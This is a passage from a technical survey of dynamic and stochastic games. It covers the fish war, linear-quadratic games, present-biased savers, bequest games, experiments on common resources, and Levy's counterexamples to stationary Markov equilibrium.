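Together the countries take two thirds of the stock every period. If they managed it jointly, they would take half. They take more when they compete because a country that leaves a fish gives up all of that catch, while its rival gets part of the benefit. With δ = 0.9 and α = 5/9, the stock settles at 0.253 under competition and 0.420 under joint management. Although the countries take a larger share under competition, each catches only 0.084 per period instead of 0.105. With ten countries, only one eleventh of the stock would remain after each period's fishing.

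Logarithmic payoffs have no lower bound, so the usual argument for continuity at infinity does not apply. The game also has a stationary equilibrium in which both countries always try to take all the fish. The fish are gone after one period, and both countries' total payoffs are minus infinity. Neither country can prevent this alone, because its rival would take whatever it left.

In the equilibrium that Levhari and Mirman study, each country reacts to the stock but not to the other's past behaviour. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, allowed strategies in the same model to depend on history, and gave conditions under which they lead to an efficient outcome. For example, suppose that each country takes a quarter of the stock until one of them takes more, after which both take a third for ever. With αδ = 0.5, the most profitable deviation is to take three eighths. Leaving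 out a term that depends only on the current stock, the average payoffs are

cooperating: log(1/8)

deviating: (1−δ) log(9/64) + δ log(1/9).

These are equal at δ = 1/2, and cooperating is better when δ is higher. Since α is below 1 and αδ = 1/2, δ must be above 1/2, so the threat always works in this case.

### When a longer horizon does not lead to one answer

In the fish war, the shares in the finite games approach the stationary share smoothly. Linear-quadratic games can also be solved by backward induction, but they are less well behaved. In these games, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the players' actions, plus random noise, and each player's cost depends on the squares of the state and of the player's own action. Engineers use them to model robots, self-driving cars and electricity markets.

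Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games*, study players who minimise their average cost, without discounting, and whose actions are proportional to the state. They assume that the equations for each period have a single solution, so every finite game has exactly one equilibrium of this kind, but the endless game can have several.

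In one of their examples, the state grows fivefold each period if nobody acts, and two players each want to keep it near zero. The same action costs player 2 twice as much as player 1. Solving the equations for a stationary equilibrium gives three answers. For each unit of the state, the players' corrections and what is left next period are:

| | Player 1's correction | Player 2's correction | Left over |
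|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 does most of the work | 4.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The players share the work | 2.21 | 2.46 | 0.33 |
| Player 2 does most of the work | 0.22 | 4.57 | 0.20 |

In a finite version, each player also faces a penalty that depends on the final state. With a single decision-maker, this penalty stops mattering as the horizon grows, but with two players it determines which equilibrium the early periods approach. Salizzoni and colleagues tried a million combinations of final penalties and found that the solutions approached one of the two lopsided equilibria. The equilibrium in which the players share the work is unstable. If the final state matters slightly more to one player, that player does a little more of the work in the last period, and the imbalance grows with each step back in time.

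They also prove that the stationary equilibria are exactly the solutions that backward induction leaves unchanged. Any of them, including the unstable one, is therefore the equilibrium of a finite game with suitable final costs, but choosing those costs requires already knowing the equilibrium.

Salizzoni and colleagues generated games at random and found that backward induction converged in all of them when the state was a single number. It converged less often when the state had more dimensions. Some games entered cycles, like the one Zinkevich and colleagues found, and others kept moving within limits without settling. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that any such cycle is an equilibrium of the endless game, although their evidence that cycles exist is numerical. In a five-step example, the full cycle brings the state under control, but one of its five rules, used permanently, would make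 the state grow more than threefold per period. This matters for systems that repeatedly solve a short finite game and carry out only the first step, because they can end up using one rule permanently.

Some games have a structure that prevents such behaviour. *A constructive study of Markov equilibria in stochastic games with strategic complementarities* (Balbus, Reffett and Woźny, 2014) covers games in which a player who does more makes the others better off and gives them a reason to do more too. In its example, two partners decide each period whether to keep working together. If we start from continuation payoffs of zero and work backwards, always choosing the equilibrium with the lowest actions, the payoffs can only rise, so they converge. If we start from the highest conceivable payoffs and always choose the equilibrium with the highest actions, the payoffs can only fall, so they converge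 too. The limits are the lowest and highest stationary equilibria, and all the others lie between them. The fish war is not in this class because a larger catch hurts the other country.

*Turnpike* results give conditions under which a long finite game is close to a stationary solution for most of its length. The name comes from long car journeys, in which the driver joins the motorway soon after setting off and leaves it only near the destination. *Turnpike Estimates and Limiting Behavior for N-Player Differential Games Under Displacement Monotonicity* (Cohen and Zitridis, 2026) proves such a result for continuous-time games in which each player controls their own state, subject to random shocks, and has costs that may depend on everyone's state.

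The first main condition is that each player's own running cost is strongly convex, so that moving away from the best state and action becomes costly quickly. The second, displacement monotonicity, concerns the costs Fᵢ that link the players. For any two lists of states x and y,

Σ (Fᵢ′(x) − Fᵢ′(y)) (xᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ 0,

where Fᵢ′ is the effect of player i's own state on player i's cost. With two players and linking costs of xᵢ²/2 + b x₁x₂, this holds when b is between −1 and 1. Roughly, a player's own state must matter at least as much as the other player's. The costs at the end of the game must meet the same condition.

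Cohen and Zitridis prove that at time s in a game that lasts from 0 to T, the distance between the distribution of the players' states and the stationary distribution is at most a constant times

e^(−cs) + e^(−c(T−s)).

The first term reflects the starting point and the second reflects the end of the game. If c is 1 per year and the game lasts 20 years, each term is about 0.00005 at the halfway point. The stationary distribution does not depend on the final costs, so the final costs cannot select among several outcomes as they do in the linear-quadratic example. But in Cohen and Zitridis's games, a player who deviates does not change the others' actions, which depend only on the starting point and the random shocks. In Salizzoni and colleagues' example, the players respond to the current state, and therefore to each other's deviations.

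### One owner who keeps changing their mind

Now suppose that a single owner has the whole stock. The stock regrows as before, and consuming c still gives a payoff of log c. Only the owner's time preferences are different. If u_t is the payoff in period t, the owner in period t wants to maximise

u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + …).

When β = 1, this is ordinary discounting. When β is below 1, the owner gives extra weight to the present, a pattern economists call quasi-hyperbolic or quasi-geometric discounting. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, for example, the owner plans to turn down 100 next period to get 120 a period later, but takes the 100 when the time comes.

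The environment is still stationary, and the owner has the same preferences over delays at every date. But these preferences are not stationary in Halevy's sense, so the owner's plans are inconsistent over time. Economists therefore treat the owner at each date as a separate player, or self, who chooses only that period's consumption and knows that later selves will make their own choices. Each self moves only once, so it is enough to check single deviations, and continuity at infinity is not needed.

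Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith (2002), in *Equilibrium Welfare and Government Policy with Quasi-geometric Discounting*, solve this game. Today's self discounts the payoffs after tomorrow relative to tomorrow's by δ alone, so the continuation payoff is again A + B log x with B = 1/(1−αδ). Its weight today is βδ. The best consumption c therefore satisfies

1/c = αβδB/(x − c), so c = x(1−αδ)/(1−αδ+αβδ).

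With αδ = 0.5, the owner consumes half of the stock each period if β = 1 and 0.625 of it if β = 0.6. If there is a last period, an owner with β = 0.6 consumes a share of 1 with one period left, 0.769 with two, 0.690 with three and 0.656 with four. The share approaches 0.625 as the number of remaining periods grows.

If today's self could bind the later ones, it would still consume 0.625 of the stock today, but would make every later self consume only half. Each self wants the higher saving rate to start with the next self. With δ = 0.9 and α = 5/9, the stock settles at 0.293 without commitment, but would settle at 0.420 if later selves kept to the plan. The successive selves overuse the stock much as the two countries do, although there is only one owner.

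Someone who sees only what the owner consumes cannot detect the disagreement, because an owner with β = 1 and δ = 0.675 would behave exactly the same way. Krusell and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for an economy with many savers, but they also show that people can be better off in one economy than in another with identical saving.

They also find, surprisingly, that a government planner can do worse than the market for today's consumers. The planner makes the saving decisions for everyone and has the same changing preferences as the consumers. With the numbers above, the planner saves 37.5 per cent of output, while consumers who save individually at market prices save 46.9 per cent. The market outcome is better for today's consumers because they want their later selves to save more. An extra unit saved today makes the next self richer, which leads that self to save more. The planner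 expects this effect to be weaker, because more saving throughout the economy lowers the return on capital, whereas a single consumer takes the return as given.

### Saving rules with jumps

The formula for the owner's consumption depends on logarithmic payoffs and the particular way the stock regrows. In other models, there may be infinitely many stationary equilibria or none, and any that exist may be discontinuous.

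A stationary equilibrium without randomisation may not exist. Suppose that doing a chore brings a one-time utility loss of 4, and that each period it remains undone brings a loss of 1. Again β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9. If tomorrow's self will do the chore, today's self waits, because the discounted loss from waiting is 1 + 0.54 × 4 = 3.16, which is less than 4. If no later self will ever do it, the loss from waiting is 1 + 0.54 × 10 = 6.4, so today's self does it now. Neither "always do it" nor "never do it" is an equilibrium. In a stationary equilibrium with randomisation, each self does the chore with probability 2/9. Another equilibrium has no randomisation but depends on the date, with only every fourth self willing to do the chore. With β = 1, the first self would do it.

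Alj and Haurie showed in 1983 that a stationary equilibrium in random strategies always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. If the stock can take any value, today's self may have no best choice. For example, suppose the next self saves only if the stock is above 1, and today's self wants to leave just enough to make that happen. There is no smallest number above 1, so no amount is best. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari gave early examples of non-existence in 1973.

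Jumps can arise because each self's patience depends on what the next self will do. Harris and Laibson (2001), in *Dynamic Choices of Hyperbolic Consumers*, study a consumer who has an uncertain income and a limit on borrowing. They show that such a consumer acts as if the discount rate rose and fell with m, the fraction of an extra unit of wealth that the next self would consume. The effective discount factor is

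δ(1 − (1−β)m).

Today's self discounts by δ if the next self would save everything extra (m = 0), and by βδ if the next self would consume it all (m = 1). For the owner above, m is 0.625, so the factor is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.625) = 0.675, as in the comparison with an ordinary saver. But if m varies with wealth, the discount factor does too, and each self's consumption rule affects the previous self's.

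As a result, consumption may fall when wealth rises, or drop suddenly at some level of wealth. *Instantaneous Gratification* (Harris and Laibson, 2004) reports that these problems arise only in a limited range of cases, notably when people are much less averse to risk than logarithmic payoffs imply. The paper also proposes a continuous-time model of a consumer who is impatient only about the immediate present. In this model, consumption rises smoothly with wealth, and there is only one equilibrium.

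The opposite problem, too many equilibria, appears even without uncertainty. Krusell and Smith (2002), in *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, construct a continuum of stationary equilibria in which saving rises in steps. Each equilibrium is built from a chosen long-run level for the amount that each self leaves and a chosen infinite sequence of smaller amounts s₀ < s₁ < s₂ < … that approaches it. A self who inherits at least s₁ but less than s₂ leaves s₂, one who inherits at least s₂ but less than s₃ leaves s₃, and so on.

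Say today's self is supposed to leave s₂. If it left slightly more, the next self would still leave s₃ and would consume the whole extra return. That isn't worth the sacrifice today if an extra unit saved returns less than 1/(βδ). If today's self left slightly less than s₂, the next self would leave only s₂ instead of s₃ and would consume the difference. The steps are chosen so that the next self is just indifferent between leaving s₂ and s₃. But today's self cares more than the next self does about what happens after tomorrow, so it strictly prefers that the next self leave s₃. The construction depends on this disagreement, so it fails when β = 1 and the selves agree.

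It works for any long-run level at which the return on an extra unit saved is between 1 + (1−δ)/(βδ) and 1/(βδ). With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, these limits are 1.19 and 1.85. For the owner above, the long-run stock could be anywhere from 0.222 to 0.388, if the initial stock is close enough to the chosen level. The smooth rule leads to a stock of 0.293. Maliar and Maliar (2006) also note that the model with the simple formula has infinitely many discontinuous solutions besides the smooth one.

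How much to save has a definite answer when the horizon is finite. Krusell and Smith point out that when it is infinite, two identical people in identical circumstances may choose differently, even though each considers only their current wealth. Krusell and colleagues therefore accept only equilibria that are limits of finite-horizon ones, which leaves only the smooth rule when payoffs are logarithmic. This restriction makes prediction possible, but it is the analyst's choice, and nothing in the endless game requires the saver's successive selves to follow it.

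When Krusell and colleagues had no formula and tried to compute the values by repeated updating, the values tended to cycle instead of converging. They suspect that having many equilibria causes this, because even a fairly long finite game has many near-solutions. The general limit theorem suggests why, since it links every equilibrium of an endless game to approximate equilibria of finite ones. Krusell and colleagues therefore look directly for a smooth rule.

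### Generations and random shocks

The successive selves can also be generations of a family. Each generation consumes part of what it inherits and leaves the rest to the next. It gives its grandchildren more weight relative to its children than the children do. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced a model of this kind in 1968.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2014), in *Stationary Markov perfect equilibria in risk sensitive stochastic overlapping generations models*, show how chance can restore the existence of a stationary equilibrium. They assume that the next generation's stock is drawn from one of a fixed, finite list of probability distributions. The current generation's choice affects only the probability of each distribution, and does so continuously, so the current generation can no longer aim for a stock just above the point where its children would change their behaviour. It cares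 only about the average result under each distribution, and a jump at a single level of the stock does not affect an average over a continuous range.

Under this assumption and some mild technical conditions, they prove that a stationary equilibrium exists, possibly with randomisation. If no distribution on the list gives positive probability to any single stock, an equilibrium exists without randomisation. The stock is then random enough that generations can produce the same averages by consuming more at some stocks and less at others, instead of randomising at every stock.

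In one of their examples, a generation inherits a stock s between 0 and 1, consumes a and saves s − a. With probability s − a, the next stock is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and otherwise it is 0. A generation's payoff is its own consumption plus four times its children's. If f is the children's average consumption when the stock is not lost, the expected payoff is

a + 4f(s − a).

If 4f were above 1, every generation would save everything and f would be 0. If 4f were below 1, every generation would consume everything and f would be 1/2. Both cases are contradictory, so f must be exactly 1/4 in equilibrium, and any consumption rule with that average is an equilibrium. For instance, every generation could consume half of its stock, or it could consume everything when the stock is at most 0.707 and nothing when it is larger. Random shocks guarantee an equilibrium in this model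 but do not make it unique.

Risk aversion narrows the set of equilibria. For one moderate level of risk aversion in the same example, there is only one equilibrium, apart from how ties are resolved: each generation consumes the whole stock if it is at most 0.902 and nothing if it is larger. At higher levels of risk aversion, every generation consumes everything, because saving may leave its children with nothing.

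Shocks of this kind are sufficient but not always necessary. In *Stochastic bequest games*, Balbus, Jaskiewicz and Nowak (2015) prove that a stationary equilibrium exists in a bequest game even when some stocks have positive probability. Their result also holds when what the parents leave fully determines the next stock.

### How people manage a shared resource

Vespa (2020), in *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, tested whether people overuse a shared stock as the fish war predicts. Participants' choices changed the game they faced next, and strategies that depended on the past could have supported the efficient outcome, but people found it difficult to cooperate. The most common behaviour was consistent with equilibrium strategies that ignore the past, even when cooperation would have brought large gains. These strategies became less popular as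 those gains grew.

This supports the stationary prediction for the fish war more clearly than the idea that people disregard history, because someone who would have rewarded a cautious partner but never met one makes the same choices as someone who looks only at the stock.

Other experiments suggest that the answer depends on how the players affect each other. *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection* reports on a prisoner's dilemma with two states. Most participants based their choices on both the state and recent play, and coordinated on the efficient outcome. In that game, a player's action affected both the partner's immediate payoff and the next state. When the experimenters removed either effect, more people responded to the state alone, as the stationary equilibrium predicts. In the fish war, a player's action affects the other player only through the next state, which may help explain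 why Vespa's participants cooperated so little.

In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, pairs of people played a game with several equilibria in which they extracted a resource in continuous time. Different pairs settled at different long-run stocks, and their strategies only partly matched the equilibrium strategies. Some people followed simple rules of thumb, which kept the stock at about the level of the best equilibrium. Aggressive strategies depended on the size of the initial stock, so a healthy initial stock may help people avoid the worst outcomes.

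## Levy's games: discounted games with no stationary equilibrium

The fish war has a stationary equilibrium even though the stock can take any value, but Levhari and Mirman found it with a formula that works only for their model. For decades, game theorists looked for a general theorem on whether every discounted game with finitely many players and actions, bounded payoffs and a continuum of states has a stationary equilibrium. One always exists if there are finitely or countably many states, or if the game is zero-sum with a continuum of states. An early published proof for the general case contained an error. Levy (2013) settled the question with a counterexample in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*.

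### An endless sequence of signs

A state in Levy's first game consists of the name of the player whose turn it is and an endless sequence of symbols, each +1 or −1. The player chooses left or right. If play continues, the first symbol drops off the sequence and the turn passes to the next player. Nothing in the game is random, and everyone sees every move. The first symbol determines what the choice does:

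| First symbol | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Player gets 0, play continues | Player gets 0.3, play ends |
| −1 | Player gets 0.7, play ends | Player gets 0, play continues |

The choice also affects whoever moved just before, who gets 1/δ if the current player chooses left and 0 otherwise. Discounted by one period, 1/δ is worth 1. If the next player would choose left with probability ℓ, the current player therefore compares

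first symbol +1: left gives ℓ, right gives 0.3

first symbol −1: left gives 0.7, right gives ℓ.

So players want to copy the next player when their first symbol is +1 and do the opposite when it is −1. (The players take turns in a fixed rotation, which Levy makes long enough that a player's next turn hardly matters. With δ = 0.9, 58 players are enough.)

Suppose this game has a stationary equilibrium, and let m be the probability that the player randomises in a state chosen by a fair coin toss for each symbol. If the next player does not randomise, ℓ is 0 or 1 and the current player strictly prefers one action. So whenever a player randomises, the next player must too.

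But two states lead to each next state, one beginning with +1 and the other with −1. The player with +1 strictly prefers left if ℓ is at least 1/2, and the player with −1 strictly prefers left if ℓ is at most 1/2, so at most one of them can randomise. The two states are equally likely, so m is at most half the probability that the next player randomises. That probability is also m, so m must be 0.

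So in almost every state, the player chooses one action with certainty. That action depends on the next player's, which depends on the one after, and so on. Reversing any single symbol, however far along the sequence, reverses the current player's action. In effect, the player would have to know whether the number of −1s in the sequence is even or odd, but this number is almost always infinite.

No measurable strategy behaves like this, and game theorists require strategies to be measurable so that expected payoffs are well defined. Measurability here means, roughly, that a rule based on only the first k symbols can agree with the strategy in as large a share of states as we like, if k is large enough. Suppose such a rule agrees with the strategy in 90 per cent of states. Reversing symbol k + 1 in every state changes the strategy's action almost everywhere but never changes the rule's action,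 so the two then agree in only 10 per cent of states. But reversing a fair coin toss only rearranges the states, so it cannot change the share in which they agree. Levy derives the contradiction from the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, a theorem about events that do not depend on the order of the first few tosses.

The result depends on requiring strategies to be measurable. The axiom of choice provides non-measurable rules whose output reverses whenever one symbol does, and in a game without chance their payoffs are still well defined. Levy accepts that one can drop measurability in such games, but then nobody can construct the strategies.

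The difficulty also disappears if the players have memory. Suppose the first player chooses left, and each later player chooses left if an even number of −1s have dropped off since play began, and right otherwise. Each player's action then relates to the next player's in the required way, so this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It requires memory because the state does not record when play began.

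The game has no stationary ε-equilibrium either, if ε is below about 0.001. Small changes to the payoffs, the transitions or the discount factor do not create one. The game also has no subgame-perfect equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the date and the state. In such an equilibrium, the probability that a player randomises in one period would be at most half the probability in the next period, a quarter of the probability in the period after that, and so on, so it would again be zero. The rest of the argument then applies.

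### Absolutely continuous transitions

In Levy's first game, today's state and action determine tomorrow's state exactly. Many early economic models, including the fish war, have this feature, but later theorists usually assume that transitions are absolutely continuous. This means that there is one fixed probability distribution λ over the states such that any set of states with probability zero under λ also has probability zero tomorrow, whatever today's state and actions. The chance that tomorrow's state lies in a set E then has a density q:

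Q(E | s, a) = ∫_E q(s′ | s, a) dλ(s′).

Levy's first game violates this condition, because λ would have to give positive probability to every point that could be tomorrow's state. There are uncountably many such points, but a probability distribution can give positive probability to only countably many.

When the condition holds, what players do in a single state of probability zero doesn't affect anyone's continuation payoff. Levy cites theorems showing that such games have stationary ε-equilibria for every ε > 0, and exact stationary equilibria if the players can coordinate on a public random signal. Neither conclusion holds for his first game.

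Levy's 2013 paper included a second game, meant to show that absolutely continuous transitions do not guarantee an exact stationary equilibrium without such a signal. It used a two-player game due to Kohlberg and Mertens, whose equilibria form a closed loop. For each point on the loop, Levy needed a slightly altered game with no equilibrium near that point. Andrew McLennan found that the altered games had additional equilibria, some of them near the point they were supposed to avoid, and proved that no other starting game would work either. Levy and McLennan explain the error in *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"* (2015), and present a new game by Levy that shows what the second one was meant to show.

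### The corrected example

The new game has eight players, and its state is a number t between 0 and 1. After each period, play either moves to a new state chosen uniformly between t and 1, with probability at most 1/16, or jumps to state 1 and stays there, with payoffs of 0 for ever. All stage payoffs are proportional to 1 − t.

Two of the players, A and B, choose actions that determine most of the payoffs of two others, C and D. Leaving out the factor 1 − t and some small terms, C and D get:

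| | B chooses left | B chooses middle | B chooses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chooses up | 1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses down | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A and B each get 1 in the four cells without zeros and 0 in the other two, so those four cells are equilibria between A and B. Some mixtures of neighbouring cells are also equilibria: up with a mix of left and middle, middle with a mix of up and down, and down with a mix of middle and right. On a graph of C's and D's payoffs, these equilibria trace three sides of a square around (0, 0), so C and D never both get 0. Tiny changes to the payoffs of A and B can make any one of the four corners the only equilibrium.

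The remaining four players link these tiny changes to the future. C can make play slightly more likely to continue, and in equilibrium does so with probability 1/2 + ω/16, where ω is C's expected future payoff. D behaves in the same way. Players E and F gain by guessing whether these probabilities are above or below 1/2, and their guesses alter the payoffs of A and B. As a result, C's payoff today is negative if ω is positive, and positive if ω is negative. The same is true of D, except when one of the two future payoffs is small compared with the other.

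To see why a stationary equilibrium is impossible, consider C alone. Let V(t) be C's payoff from state t onwards, and add up these payoffs over all the states above t:

W(t) = ∫_t^1 V(s) ds.

W(t) has the same sign as C's expected future payoff in state t, so V(t) has the opposite sign. As t rises, W changes at the rate −V(t). So if W is positive in any state, it keeps rising from there, and if it is negative, it keeps falling. But W(1) is 0 because no states remain above 1, so W must be 0 everywhere and V must be 0 in almost every state. For both players, Levy and McLennan apply the same argument to the sum of the two squared Ws. Both Vs would then have to be 0, which the square rules out.

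The game needs both C and D. Without D, if small changes to A's and B's payoffs could give C either 1 or −1, then some small change would also give C exactly 0. With both players, the equilibrium payoffs to C and D can go around (0, 0) without passing through it.

A and B might also end up somewhere else on the square when E or F is indifferent between two guesses. The game therefore tilts the dividing lines between the guesses by an amount that varies with t as jaggedly as a path of Brownian motion, the random movement of a particle in a liquid. The Ws change smoothly, so they meet these lines only in a negligible set of states.

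This game has no stationary equilibrium at any discount factor, whereas the number of players in Levy's first game depends on δ. It does have an equilibrium that depends on the date, in which C and D both get positive payoffs in even periods and negative ones in odd periods, whatever the state. Each period's expected future payoff then has the same sign as the next period's payoff, as the game requires.

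### Where the fixed-point proof breaks down

Suppose the players expect continuation payoffs v, which specify a number for each player and state. Let P_v(s) be the set of Nash equilibrium payoffs of the auxiliary one-shot game in state s, and let R(v) be the set of measurable functions that pick one element of P_v(s) in each state. A stationary equilibrium corresponds to a v that belongs to R(v). The Fan–Glicksberg theorem, an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, would provide such a v if R(v) were always convex and the set of pairs (v, w) with w in R(v) were closed under limits. As He and Sun explain, both conditions can fail.

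Convexity fails because an average of two equilibrium payoffs is often not an equilibrium payoff. In the corrected example, C and D can get (1, 1) or (−1, −1) in equilibrium, but not their average, (0, 0).

Stationary ε-equilibria need not converge to an equilibrium as ε shrinks. In the corrected example, the states can be divided into thin strips, with A and B playing the corner (1, 1) in every other strip and (−1, −1) in the rest. Above any t, positive and negative payoffs nearly cancel, so W is close to 0, and E and F lose almost nothing by guessing as these strategies require. This is a stationary ε-equilibrium, and ε shrinks as the strips become thinner. But the value functions do not converge in any particular state. Only their averages over ranges of states do, and their limit is 0, which is not an equilibrium payoff in any state below 1.

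We could avoid this by requiring the values to converge in every state, but then the sequence of ever-thinner strips would have no convergent subsequence. The theorem needs a convergent subsequence, and one is guaranteed only when there are finitely or countably many states.

Working with strategies instead of payoffs does not help. Suppose two drivers both keep left in every other strip and both keep right in the rest, so they never collide. As the strips become thinner, each driver's strategy approaches an even mixture of left and right, but two drivers who independently follow that mixture collide half the time.

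Having infinitely many strategic choices does not by itself cause this problem. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) considers games with finitely many states in which each player can give the periods any weights with a finite sum, instead of discounting at a constant rate. The players may need a different rule for each date, so an equilibrium is an infinite but countable list of mixed actions. Because the list is countable, every sequence of such lists has a subsequence that converges for each date and state, and a fixed-point theorem gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium in Markov strategies.

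### Signals, noise and coarser transitions

Nowak and Raghavan proved in 1992 that a stationary equilibrium exists under absolute continuity if everyone sees a new random number at the start of each period, even though the number affects nothing. Players can then average two equilibria by playing one when the number is below some cut-off and the other when it is above. The set of expected payoffs in each state, before the number appears, is therefore convex, so the fixed-point theorem applies. In the corrected example, a public coin toss is enough. A and B play (1, 1) after heads and (−1, −1) after tails. C and D then expect 0 from the future, so E and F are indifferent and can also base their actions on the coin.

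Some games have enough randomness without a public signal. In *Noisy Stochastic Games*, Duggan (2012) assumes that the state includes a noise component, such as a demand shock. No single value of the noise has positive probability, and the noise does not depend directly on the previous state or actions. Unlike a public signal, it may affect payoffs.

For example, suppose the auxiliary game has two equilibria, with payoffs (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the noise r is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the players use the first equilibrium when r is below c and the second otherwise, their expected payoffs are

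(1 + 2c, 3 − 2c).

As c goes from 0 to 1, this gives every weighted average of the two, and c = 1/2 gives (2, 2). If the noise also multiplies all payoffs by 1 + r, the even split becomes (3, 3), which the players can reach with c ≈ 0.58. The players cannot get the average payoff at any particular r, but the previous period's players care only about the average over r.

Private scrap values in industry models also add noise, but they work by making each firm's behaviour change smoothly, not by letting firms coordinate on a shared signal.

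He and Sun's condition, which they call a coarser transition kernel, covers both a public signal and Duggan's noise. It requires that the density q(s′ | s, a) depend only on partial information about tomorrow's state s′, and that enough variation remain among the states that share this information. Suppose s′ consists of h′ and r′, and the density depends only on h′. Continuation payoffs then depend on tomorrow's values only through their average over r′ for each h′. Take a fixed point v of the convexified problem, which exists by the argument for public signals. For each h′, the players can choose an actual equilibrium at each r′ so that the average payoff over r′ matches v's. This leaves continuation payoffs unchanged, so v's auxiliary games stay the same and the chosen equilibria form a stationary equilibrium.

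The density may also be a finite sum

q(s′ | s, a) = q₁(s′, s, a) ρ₁(s′) + … + q_J(s′, s, a) ρ_J(s′),

in which each q_j uses only the partial information about s′, and each ρ_j can use all of it but not today's state or actions. The players then have to match J weighted averages instead of one, which is still possible. This allows the distribution of tomorrow's shocks to depend on finitely many features of today's play. In He and Sun's example, two firms set prices from a finite list, and those prices influence the next demand shock. The finite list of distributions that Jaśkiewicz and Nowak used for bequests also fits this form.

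The corrected example does not meet the condition. From state t, the density of the next state is zero below t and positive above it. Since t can be any number, knowing the value of every density at the next state is enough to locate that state exactly, so no variation remains for the players to average over.

He and Sun show that their proof does not extend to infinite sums, because infinitely many weighted averages can determine a function completely. They call their condition minimal for this method of proof. Some games that violate it, such as the fish war, still have stationary equilibria.

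### A theorem that conflicts with the counterexample

Fu and Page (2022), in *Discounted Stochastic Games, the 3M Property and Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria*, claim that no such condition is necessary and that every discounted game meeting the usual assumptions, including absolute continuity, has a stationary equilibrium. They require convex sets of actions, but note that the mixed strategies over a finite list of actions form a convex set. Their theorem therefore applies to Levy and McLennan's game and contradicts the counterexample.

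Fu and Page argue that the counterexample depends on equilibria that form a circle, and that such a circle cannot rule out a stationary equilibrium under their assumptions. Levy and McLennan used Kohlberg and Mertens's circular game in a 2014 draft of the corrigendum, but remarked that its circular shape did not seem to matter. The published version uses three sides of a square, which do not form a closed loop.

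Two later corrections, *Corrigendum Discounted Stochastic Games, the 3M Property and Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria* (2023) and *Corrigendum A Fixed Point Theorem for Measurable Selection Valued Correspondences* (2023), limit the claim to games in which the reference distribution λ gives no single state positive probability. In Levy and McLennan's game, λ gives positive probability to one state, the final state 1, but we can replace that state with an interval of final states, all with payoffs of 0, and choose one of them at random when play ends. The new game meets the narrower conditions, and the argument about W still applies, so it has no stationary equilibrium either. The same game contradicts *K-Correspondences, USCOs, and fixed point problems arising in discounted stochastic games*, which makes a similar claim.

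The counterexample contradicts the existence claim, and it is more convincing because its proof is short and mostly elementary, while the existence claim has already needed correction. Other researchers accept the counterexample. *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022) uses it to show that there is no stationary equilibrium even if the players care only about their expected payoffs from a random initial state.

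### Equilibria with memory

If strategies can depend on the whole history, an equilibrium exists. Mertens and Parthasarathy proved in 1987 that every discounted stochastic game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium if its payoffs are bounded and its payoffs and transitions change continuously with the actions. The continuity requirement holds automatically when there are finitely many actions, so the theorem covers both of Levy's games. Levy's *Existence of SPE in Discounted Stochastic Games; Revisited and Simplified* (2015) extracts the main steps of the original proof, which was long and very general.

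The proof resembles Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's method of promised payoffs, with a separate set of payoffs for each state. One shrinks these sets, then chooses promises that support each remaining payoff. Choosing the promises is technically difficult because the choices must be jointly measurable in all the variables.

The proof does not need convexity, because the promises for tomorrow can depend on today's state and on what the players were promised for today. Two different states today can lead to the same state tomorrow, and the players can then behave differently depending on which one they came from, whereas in a stationary equilibrium they would have to behave the same way. Levy notes that when the action sets are finite, the players need to remember only past states, not past actions.

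One period of memory is often enough for an equilibrium to exist. In *A note on semi-Markov perfect equilibria in discounted stochastic games*, Barelli and Duggan (2014) prove that there is an equilibrium in which each player's action depends only on the current state, the previous state and the previous actions, provided that transitions are absolutely continuous with respect to a distribution that gives no single state positive probability. Their proof removes the public signal from Nowak and Raghavan's equilibrium. For each previous state and action profile, the players divide the possible new states among different equilibria to reproduce the average that the signal provided.

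The same idea works in Levy and McLennan's game. If the previous state was t, let A and B play the corner (1, 1) when the new state is below c and (−1, −1) when it is above, where

1 − c = (1 − t)/√2.

Payoffs shrink in proportion to 1 minus the state, so the positive and negative parts cancel exactly, and C and D each have an expected payoff of 0. The cut-off is 0.29 from state 0, 0.51 from state 0.3, and 0.65 from state 0.5. A stationary strategy cannot use these cut-offs because it depends only on the current state. In state 0.4, for example, the players would need to know whether they came from state 0, which puts them above the cut-off, or from state 0.3, which puts them below it.

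Chakrabarti states a more general theorem that requires only that transitions change continuously with actions. An earlier proof of his contained an error, which Barelli and Duggan's result partly repaired. The more general theorem is at least consistent with Levy's first game, where one period of memory is enough even though transitions are not absolutely continuous. Suppose each player chooses left with probability about 0.3 if the previous state began with +1 and about 0.7 if it began with −1. The previous player is then indifferent in both cases, so randomising is a best reply.

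These equilibria violate Maskin and Tirole's principle that bygones are bygones, even though nobody is punishing or rewarding anyone.

### When subgame-perfect equilibria do not exist

With a continuum of actions, a game may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, even in strategies that depend on the full history. Harris, Reny and Robson showed this in 1995 with a game that has only two stages and two players in each, where only one player has a continuum of actions. The cause is the same convexity problem. He and Sun (2020), in *Dynamic games with (almost) perfect information*, illustrate this problem with a variant of a 2003 game by Luttmer and Mariotti, in which the players move one at a time.

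Player 1 chooses a number a₁ between 0 and 1, and then player 2 chooses a₂ in the same range. Chance draws x uniformly between −(2 − a₁ − a₂) and 2 − a₁ − a₂. Two more players then move, and their equilibrium play gives players 1 and 2

(2a₁, a₂) if x is negative, and (a₁, 2a₂) if x is positive.

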